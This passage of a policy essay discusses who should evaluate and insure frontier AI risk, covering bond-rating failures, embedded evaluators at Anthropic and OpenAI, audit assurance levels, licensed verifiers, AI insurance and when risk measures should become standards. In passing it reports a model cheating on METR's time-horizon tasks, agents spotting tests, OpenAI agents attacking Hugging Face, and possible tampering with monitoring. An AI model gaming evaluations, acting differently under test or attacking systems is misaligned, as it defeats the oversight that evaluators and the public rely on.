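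| METR's time horizon | Partly: good for trends, poor for close rankings | Failed for GPT-5.6 Sol: the result depends on the rule for cheating | Partly: only tasks with clear answers | Never faced |

Some of these failures would be fairly easy to investigate without waiting for a disaster. Two panels could grade the same nine developers without seeing each other's grades. Two companies could each apply their own capability levels to the same set of test results and publish any differences in the levels they assign.

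The last column is harder to fill in, though it is possible for everyday harms. Researchers could check whether chatbots with worse AILuminate grades went on to cause more harm per user. Outside researchers would need the companies' help, because the companies have the usage figures and often the best records of what went wrong.

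## Who should rate AI risk, and who should pay?

Most of the checks in the previous section need models, records or staff time that only a developer can provide, and the people who do the checks have to be paid. AI companies, charitable donors and governments now pay for evaluation, and insurers are beginning to.

| Who pays | Who decides what the evaluator sees | Who loses if the rating is too lenient | Likely bias |
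|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Mostly its customers and the public | Leniency |
| An insurer | The insurer, for any company that wants cover | The insurer up to the policy's limit, then everyone else | Little interest in losses it doesn't insure |
| The state | The law, or the developer if no law applies | The public | Whatever suits the government of the day |
| A donor | The developer | The public | The donor's opinions or investments |

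Only the insurer loses its own money directly when a rating is too lenient. Donors and governments can fund an evaluator so that it doesn't depend on a developer's fees, but the evaluator still can't get access inside the company unless the developer agrees or a law requires it.

### How bond ratings failed

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its main danger is that the borrower won't repay. In 1909, John Moody began grading American railway bonds and sold the grades to investors in a manual. Investors who found the grades unreliable could stop buying the manual.

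Regulators then began to use the ratings in their rules. In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, so a rating limited what a bank could buy even if the bank disagreed with it. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from agencies it recognised.

In the early 1970s, the agencies also began to charge the companies and governments that issue bonds. Photocopiers had made it easy to share a manual without paying for it. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 had also frightened investors, so issuers were willing to pay for a good rating to reassure them.

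This worked tolerably for three decades. An agency had thousands of issuers as customers, so it could risk annoying any one of them. Mortgage securities were different because a few investment banks brought the agencies a lot of very profitable business. To make these securities, a bank combined thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments. The safest claims got paid first and lost money only if many of the loans failed.

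The safety of mortgage securities depended on whether the loans behind them would fail together. Suppose a security loses money only if two loans both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of a loss is 1% if the loans fail independently, but 10% if a fall in house prices always makes both fail together. The rating agencies underestimated how likely the loans were to fail together, and in 2007 house prices were falling across the United States. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

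Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes the pressure on credit rating agencies to give high ratings. If an agency employee thought a security didn't deserve an AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agency would lose business at once, while the punishment for giving the AAA was years away. Standard & Poor's paid almost $1.4 billion to settle government claims in 2015 and Moody's paid about $860 million in 2017, and both companies survived.

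Issuers had been paying for ratings for more than 30 years, so their payments can't fully explain the failure. It also depended on a few powerful customers, a product with a short history, and rules that made investors want the rating whether or not they trusted it.

AI evaluation shares most of these features. There are only about a dozen leading developers, they choose their evaluators, and nobody has a long record of AI losses. Some legislatures now want to give audits legal weight. One difference is that several of the best-known evaluators don't take fees from developers, but they do need access to unreleased models, which a developer can withhold as easily as a fee. AI is also a harder case because bond investors had at least chosen to rely on the ratings, whereas most people an AI disaster could hurt will never have seen an audit report.

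### Evaluators and developers in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said these "embedded" evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

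Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Reuters also reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction.

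Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the top one. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, started there. Anthropic says it may expand a newcomer's rights once they have worked together. That is understandable for a company with secrets to protect, but it means an evaluator has to please Anthropic, or at least not alarm it, before gaining the right to publish freely.

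An evaluator can feel this pressure even when it has the right to publish. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers later changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. This concern was broader than the bond analysts' worry about losing one customer.

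Evaluators can also have too little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five working days and got four, NPR reports. Under evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to test less than it wanted to, but it disclosed all this, so readers could at least take it into account.

Developers' staff may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees may say less after such a dismissal, and an embedded evaluator relies on them to mention what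 the documents leave out.

### Who counts as independent?

In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as a developer's own senior risk staff, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer.

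Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, appears to fail that last condition. It belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses, according to NPR. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Faculty won't necessarily overlook anything, but an unfavorable report could cost Accenture money elsewhere.

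METR avoids this conflict by relying on donations. In October 2024, for example, a group of donors called The Audacious Project committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and RAND (2024), a research organisation. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that they let it use their models for free, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work at AI companies.

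An evaluator funded by donations may still not be independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil company shareholders paid for environmental inspectors in this way. His second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the Forum's conflict-of-interest standard, AEF-1. By his reading, the standard overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers at the company under evaluation, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

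These are real gaps, and the Forum could close several of them by requiring more disclosure. But Bak-Coleman gives evidence of relationships and doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding because of a donor. Funding could also bias evaluators toward alarming results, which many AI safety donors might prefer because they belong to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction seriously. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement.

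Robin Bloomfield, who assesses the safety of complex systems, including nuclear ones, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A strict ban on past connections could leave evaluators who are independent but don't know where to look for problems. One compromise is to let former employees work on narrow technical questions while someone without such ties leads the audit and signs the report.

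Governments can offer steadier funding. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, compared with an estimated 21 to 50 staff at METR, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). But the institute has relied on companies for voluntary access, and a government that wants AI investment may not welcome bad news about an AI company either.

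### How sure can an auditor be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of developers. The level indicates how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can see | What could still go unnoticed |
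|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, and some internal documents | Anything the company hides, and other systems |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the system's internals, safety records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
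| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident records of computer use | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The levels are meant to prevent the common mistake of applying an auditor's correct conclusion about one system to the whole company. For example, a developer's public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while an internal version without them has access to the company's computers. An accurate level 1 audit of the chatbot would miss the greater danger from the internal version.

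At level 1, an auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company, or a country, is trying to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would become practical by the middle of the year, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's arrangement with Anthropic clearly goes beyond level 1. It falls short of level 3, which requires full access to all models, because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret.

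Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. If nine developers each needed $5 million a year, the total would be $45 million. That is more than the whole grant to METR and RAND, but developers that spend billions on computers can clearly afford it. The difficulty is taking their money without letting them choose who gets it.

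Level 3 therefore requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Below that level, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often cap the share of a firm's income that can come from one client at 10% or 15%, which is hard to meet in an industry with so few clients. An auditor with five clients that pay equal amounts gets 20% of its income from each. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI. These organisations would gain from more auditing, although most of the paper's proposals would also make their work harder.

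### Licensed verifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. Licensed firms would work out the tests and rules needed to achieve them, and each developer would have to hire one of these firms. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any firm that failed. The firms could then change their tests every few months without a new law.

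Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a similar scheme that uses "independent verification organisations". Developers would join voluntarily and get some protection in court for verified systems. Connecticut has authorised a trial with up to five licensed verifiers from July 2027.

Scholl thinks such a market would repeat the history of bond ratings. A developer that can choose its verifier will choose the fastest and cheapest one that satisfies the law. Verifiers that go beyond the legal minimum lose customers, so all of them end up close to it. In many markets, buyers resist this because they would bear the harm themselves, as a building's owner would if it burned down. But a company that buys an AI model won't bear most of the harm if a terrorist uses the same model, and it may prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Scholl also notes that Hadfield and Clark's version would let a private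 regulator impose real penalties short of dropping a customer, while Fathom's version lacks this feature.

Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. This would work for failures that happen often enough to count. If the government allows one unauthorised action per million tasks and agents perform billions of tasks, a careless verifier's clients will soon stand out. The rarest disasters happen too seldom to expose a lenient verifier this way. Even after a visible failure, a firm may keep its licence. Scholl writes that governments have gone easy on large accounting firms because so few are left. Connecticut could face the same problem if it licenses only a handful of verifiers.

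A better reply is to stop developers from choosing their raters. Scholl mentions random assignment, which people also proposed for bond ratings, but objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that random assignment may be worth that loss. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan had the regulator assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a common pool and recheck some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories polluted less.

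The economists changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most, and smoke from a chimney is far easier to recheck than an AI model's tendency to deceive. Still, the experiment is better evidence than most in this debate. Verifiers could also still compete under random assignment if a regulator planted known faults in test systems and gave more work to the verifiers that found the most. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed that idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

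### When insurers wrote the standards

Fire insurers had a strong reason to care whether electrical equipment was safe. In 1893 they sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair in Chicago. The next year, with insurers' support, he opened a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its engineers wrote safety standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put a UL label on products that passed.

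Manufacturers paid for many of these tests, just as bond issuers paid for ratings. But the insurers who relied on UL's label also paid the fire claims, so if UL had passed dangerous lamps, they would have noticed and stopped trusting the label. Fires were also common enough for mistakes to show up quickly, and a lamp behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

Boiler inspection has a similar history. After an explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the beginning of the inspection company TÜV. The American insurers who paid for the crash-test institute described earlier also stood to gain from fewer claims.

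Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, did much less for safety. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed mostly by offering lower prices and broader cover. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped pay for the next attacks.

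The experience of cyber insurers shows that a financial interest in safety isn't enough. An insurer can send someone to inspect a sprinkler, but cyber insurers had no good way to see how well a customer protected its computers. They didn't pool their data on attacks either. An insurer that demanded better security would have lost customers to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire. Scholl's argument about verifiers therefore also applies to insurers, which were supposed to solve the problem.

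### Why insurers are leaving AI out

Many American business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they probably cover AI-related damage by default. Insurers are now preparing to exclude it. CSIS relays a report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions by subsidiaries of large insurers. More than 60 insurers have filed requests. One of the broadest exclusions, from W.R. Berkley, applies to any claim that involves the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved. An approved exclusion may not be in use yet. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own.

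Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three, had significant difficulty with five and passed one. It failed on the largest possible loss, which may be more than insurers can pay, and on information, because customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. CSIS describes the third failure in one passage as how often losses occur and in another as the average size of a loss. Insurers would have trouble with both. Losses from false or fake AI content and from lawsuits over AI have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by an airline's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case.

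The lack of information causes two problems. A company may become careless once it has insurance (moral hazard), and the companies with the riskiest AI are the most eager to buy it (adverse selection). Suppose careful companies lose $10,000 a year on average and careless ones $50,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If there are equal numbers of each, it has to charge at least $30,000 to break even. Many careful companies then don't buy, so the average loss among those left rises towards $50,000, and so does the price. An audit that could separate the two groups would let the insurer charge each a fair price.

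Specialist AI policies typically pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Its standard terms usually limit business customers' claims to the fees they paid in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, if a customer pays $20,000 a year and an agent destroys $500,000 worth of data, the customer can recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI and must bear the other $480,000 if its own policy excludes AI.

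CSIS warns that a lack of insurance could sharply slow the use of AI, and it recommends licensed verifiers as part of the remedy. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, sponsored the research. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think the worry is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will probably develop, as one did for hacking insurance. They may be right about the market, but the one for hacking insurance took about 20 years to develop and, by Schwarcz and Wolff's account, still didn't make its customers much safer.

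### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco business, is trying to set safety standards for AI agents and certify them, as UL did for lamps. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Outside evaluators test a certified agent every quarter, which suits software that changes often. A company needs the certificate to buy AIUC's insurance, which covers up to $50 million. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

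AIUC writes the standard and also earns money from insurance that requires it. If the standard is too lax, AIUC may have to pay more claims, which gives it a reason to be strict that the bond-rating agencies never had. But a demanding standard puts off customers. A young company that wants to grow may care more about this year's sales than about claims several years from now, particularly if other insurers carry part of the risk. AIUC could make its standard more credible by publishing how many applicants fail and whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones. Without such figures, buyers know that an agent met the requirements but not how much safer that makes it.

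The field is small. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, also sits on METR's board and signed the evaluators' letter on independence.

### Ordinary losses and shared ones

Insurance works best when losses are frequent, limited and independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because an AI agent makes a mistake. The insurer should expect $10 million in claims per year. If the mistakes are independent, an insurer with $25 million available for claims each year will run out less than once in 50,000 years. It will also see about ten claims every year, so it can soon learn which precautions reduce claims and offer discounts to companies that adopt them.

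Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it will hit everyone at once. The expected total is still $10 million. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year there are $1 billion in claims, 40 times what the insurer has. A century of claims might contain only one event to learn from. Relying on diversification here would repeat the mistake about mortgage securities, because it gives little protection against losses that all have the same cause.

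Insurance could therefore do a lot to reduce deleted databases, wrong invoices and bad advice from chatbots, if insurers can inspect their customers properly. It will do less about a fault in a model that thousands of companies share, and least about a catastrophe. An insurer with a limit of $50 million pays the same amount whether the damage is $60 million or $60 billion. An AI company's losses are similarly limited because it can go bankrupt.

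Governments have helped insure comparable risks before. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let private insurers cover nuclear power by limiting what they might have to pay, and reactor operators now share the cost of a large accident above that limit. A July 2026 report led by AIUC, with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a similar scheme for AI, in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry-funded pool would cover the next tens of billions. CSIS would add a federal guarantee behind both. It wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but collect data on losses before starting it. An overly generous guarantee would repeat the moral hazard on a larger scale, because developers would keep the profits from risky models while taxpayers covered the worst losses.

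No company or insurer could pay for those losses, so the public will bear most of them even without a formal guarantee. Governments therefore have the same reason to pay for inspecting the most dangerous models that fire insurers once had to pay for testing lamps.

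## When should an AI risk measure become a standard?

Auditors, insurers and government inspectors can compare their results only if they use the same measures. A measure that many parties agree to use is a standard, and it is hard to replace once companies have built their tests, contracts and insurance policies around it. AI risk measures still have serious faults, so governments that adopt one now may be stuck with those faults for years. If governments wait for a better one, companies will settle into their own practices.

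### Collingridge's dilemma and David's window

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general problem he called the "dilemma of control" (recounted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know what harm it will do while they can still change it, which is rarely possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*), and once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

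When cars were rare, a city could easily have kept them out of its centre, but few people could imagine the traffic. By the time everybody could see it, shops, homes and jobs depended on cars. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, such knowledge comes late mainly because new technologies are still changing and their effects become clear only after they are widely used, rather than because people are careless.

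In 1987 the economic historian Paul David described a similar problem with technical standards. In his well-known account, the QWERTY keyboard survived partly because typists had learned it and manufacturers built machines for them. Each new user gives the next one a reason to choose the same standard, so a small early lead can become permanent. A government can easily steer the choice only during a narrow window, before most users have committed. David called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over a standard when they know least about which one is best. He suggested that governments could use this power to keep the window open while they learn more, for example by helping a weaker competitor survive.

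Suppose replacing a safety test costs each company that uses it €50,000 for software, training and retesting. With ten users, the change costs €500,000. If the number of users triples every year, the same change costs €40.5 million four years later.

A standard can still be changed late. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over two days so that their trains could run on northern lines. But changing a risk measure also interrupts the record of results, a problem the railways didn't face. If a country changes its test in 2027, it may be unable to tell whether AI systems became safer between 2026 and 2028.

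Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling review his work and its relevance to how governments handle innovation today in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His advice implies that when a risk measure is adopted may matter less than how easy it is to revise.

### The Orange Book

American defence officials faced this choice with computer security. Until the 1960s, they could protect a computer by locking the room. Then several people began to use one machine at the same time, and some lacked clearance for the secret data on it. The Department of Defense eventually decided to publish security criteria, test commercial products against them and give each product a rating.

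The criteria became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, remembers drafts in powder blue, white and olive green between May 1982 and August 1983. The criteria defined seven classes, each of which included all the requirements of the classes below it.

| Class | What it required, roughly |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; every unrated product belonged here |
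| C1 | Users can protect their files from each other |
| C2 | Each user logs in individually, and the system records who did what |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and stops programs from passing secrets to people without clearance |
| B2 | The same, with a formal description of the security rules and a more orderly design |
| B3 | A security core small and simple enough for thorough analysis |
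| A1 | Mathematical evidence that the design follows the security rules |

Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later worked for companies that made rated products. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), he writes that vendors thought they knew what the classes meant, partly because the first public draft gave examples of real systems for each. The draft listed IBM's security product RACF under C2, but in 1984 RACF got only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones.

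The final Orange Book had no such examples, so evaluators had to work out what the text meant. For instance, they argued with vendors over whether a channel between two programs counted as a "named object". An online forum about such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator wrote there that "security relevant" meant anything evaluators felt might be relevant.

The evaluation centre published official interpretations to settle these disputes, and later products had to satisfy those too. The UC Davis lecture slides *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) call this "criteria creep". The same C2 rating therefore required more in 1994 than in 1985.

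Evaluations were also slow. Microsoft began to work with the centre in July 1992, according to Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview*, and Windows NT had a C2 rating by the summer of 1995. But the official list from that July, as quoted by Microsoft's rival Novell, showed that the rating covered only computers without a network. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and completed its evaluation on 2 December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). Windows 2000 went on sale 11 weeks later. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who worked on secure systems, complained that by the time a product had its rating, the vendor was three or four versions ahead.

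The centre's own equipment showed the effect. In 1998 the centre still ran its discussion forum on Multics, an operating system with the fairly high rating of B2. According to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998), Multics lacked many desirable network features, so the staff had to put their website on another computer.

The failure was due to low demand for the higher classes as well as slowness. The Orange Book's developers had expected vendors to start at C2 and soon move up to B1 and beyond. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers wouldn't use the secrecy labels that B1 required. In a naval experiment, an email system with such labels had proved almost unusable. Also in 1990, Digital Equipment dropped the last attempt by a major vendor to get one of the highest ratings. Lipner's figures add up to 76 completed evaluations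 between 1984 and 1998, only 15 for B2 or above.

The government then concentrated on C2, with the slogan "C2 by '92", which worked better. Agencies with national security data had to use C2 systems, and the number of ratings rose to 17 in 1994. Meanwhile, European countries had developed their own scheme, so some vendors had to go through two evaluations. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both at the end of the 1990s. By then, independent researchers had shown that rated products resisted attacks no better than unrated ones. In 2014, the American body in charge decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

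Lipner credits the Orange Book with making vendors take security seriously, and the features required for C2 are now common. But he thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, because years of research went into features that hardly anybody used. The lawyer Baker is slightly more positive in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a report for Microsoft. He considers security standards and testing the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found, but "at best a partial success".

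The Orange Book's C2 requirements were close to what vendors could already do, and they lasted. Its higher classes depended on a guess about what customers would want, and the programme took years to act on evidence that the guess was wrong. It is therefore too simple to say that the Orange Book came too early. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on Baker and experts from seven other fields, warns that early design choices are hard to scale down or undo. It also finds that the strict testing regimes for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants give strong assurance but adapt slowly.

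### The case for waiting

Someone can think that AI is very dangerous and still want to delay setting a standard, because a bad standard does harm. It directs money and talent to the wrong problems, as the Orange Book did, and it can reassure people who should be worried. Microsoft (1999) told customers that they had "formal, third-party verification of the security" of four versions of Windows. Only one, NT 4.0, was part of the Orange Book announcement, and for the other three the evaluation covered only the encryption.

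Goodhart's law is another reason to wait, because turning a measure into law makes it a target. Suppose that in 2025 a legislature had required special approval for any AI agent with a METR time horizon above 16 hours. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been above or below that limit depending on how METR counted its cheating. Under METR's usual rule it would have been below, so the law might have exempted the model partly because it cheated so much.

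Fixed numerical thresholds are especially likely to become outdated. Commenting on a draft report about AI policy in California, LawAI warns that thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training may become obsolete as algorithms improve, because a developer could then train an equally dangerous model with less computing and stay below the threshold. LawAI still supports thresholds because they keep rules narrow and proportionate, but it wants governments to update them.

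Waiting also helps if knowledge is growing quickly, because a later standard can use what evaluators have learned. In 2026, evaluators learned a lot about agents, including how often agents cheat and how often they recognise that they are being tested, and a standard from 2024 would reflect none of it.

### The case for acting early

The main argument for acting early is that researchers can't go back and collect data they missed. To find out in 2030 whether AI agents have become more or less likely to exceed their instructions, they will need comparable figures from 2026. Seismologists had kept their old recordings, so they could later calculate new kinds of magnitude from them. But AI companies withdraw old models and delete logs, and once they have done so, researchers can't apply a better measure retrospectively.

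A measure as crude as Richter's first magnitudes can be good enough for this purpose if its errors stay the same from year to year.

Delay also gives established companies more influence. They can afford to send staff to standards committees and have reason to prefer tests that their products already pass. A slow process can then protect them from competitors. In its overview of Windows NT's rating, Microsoft pointed out that Novell's product was many months of work away from the same rating. Novell replied that Windows NT's evaluation had not covered networking. Three of the largest AI developers are already planning a standards body of their own, so a government that waits may later have to choose between accepting their tests and imposing expensive changes on everyone who uses them.

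Whether it is better to set a standard now or wait depends on how long a bad standard would last. In an invented example, a bad standard costs a country €10 million a year, and so does having no standard. If the country chooses a measure now, there is a 60% chance that it is bad. Waiting two years lowers that chance to 30% but costs €20 million.

| How long a bad standard lasts | Expected cost of adopting now | Expected cost of waiting two years |
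|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 60% of €100 million = €60 million | €20 million + 30% of €100 million = €50 million |
| Three years | 60% of €30 million = €18 million | €20 million + 30% of €30 million = €29 million |

The country should adopt a standard now if it could replace a bad one after three years, but it should wait if it would have to keep a bad one for ten. This supports Collingridge's advice and suggests that supporters of early standards should work mainly on making those standards easy to replace.

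### Karnofsky's early release

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes that AI companies develop their safety frameworks the way they develop software products, by releasing them before they are perfect, seeing what goes wrong and improving them. The first version is like a "minimum viable product", just good enough to try out.

Karnofsky's reason is that careful research could take decades. To measure the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, for example, researchers would want to know which attackers it helps, with which weapons and by how much. There are no past cases to study, and good answers may be impossible until dangerous systems exist. He opposes halting either AI development or regulation until risk management matures, because either halt could last a very long time.

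Karnofsky acknowledges that early practices will often lack a full explanation or justification, and that companies will have to revise them later. He thinks critics will be tempted to attack the lack of rigour, but he would rather they ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually answers them.

One weakness of the comparison with products is that mistakes in a safety framework can go unnoticed for longer. Users complain the same day an app crashes, but nobody may notice that a safety threshold is too high until a disaster. A company could therefore revise its framework many times without learning whether any version worked. Karnofsky also has a personal interest in how people judge these frameworks, because he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

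Anthropic's policy is the longest trial of his approach, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether a revision corrected the policy or conveniently loosened it. Early release therefore works best for measures whose mistakes show up quickly, as an unclear definition in an incident form would.

### Europe's missing standards

The European Union has tried to plan a law and its technical standards together. In May 2023, more than a year before its AI Act became law, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The request covered ten subjects:

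- risk management
- data quality
- record-keeping
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- the procedure for checking that a system complies

The standards were due by 30 April 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI in products that already had their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. Without the standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law means by terms such as "appropriate" accuracy.

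The committee missed its deadline. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first of the requested standards to go out for public comment. The two bodies agreed to hand the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and to let some standards skip the final vote. That saved time but gave fewer people a say in rules that would affect the whole market.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the duties, mainly because the standards weren't ready. Under its proposal, the duties would have started once standards and other guidance were available, or by a set date at the latest. The final amendment instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. In early December 2026, companies still appeared to lack a complete set of standards.

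Supporters of waiting can say that Europe set a date for legal duties before anyone knew how to measure compliance, and then had to postpone it. Supporters of acting early can reply that the deadline made hundreds of experts start work. Both are probably right. The delay also hurt companies that had prepared for 2026, because they had already spent money that slower competitors could put off spending.

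These standards mostly describe how a company should manage risk, and few of them would produce a number. The most capable general-purpose models are covered by a different document, the EU's code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in under ten months, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025, about two months late. It was quicker to write partly because it leaves far more for companies to decide. Still, it shows that companies can be brought to use common rules without the full committee process.

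### Nine doublings

Formal standards commonly take about three years to write. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as METR's recent figures roughly suggest, agents will go through nine doublings in that time:

36 months / 4 months = 9

2⁹ = 512

An agent that could manage one-hour tasks when the committee first met could manage 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work, by the time the committee published its standard. The table shows how much this result depends on how fast agents improve and how fast the committee works.

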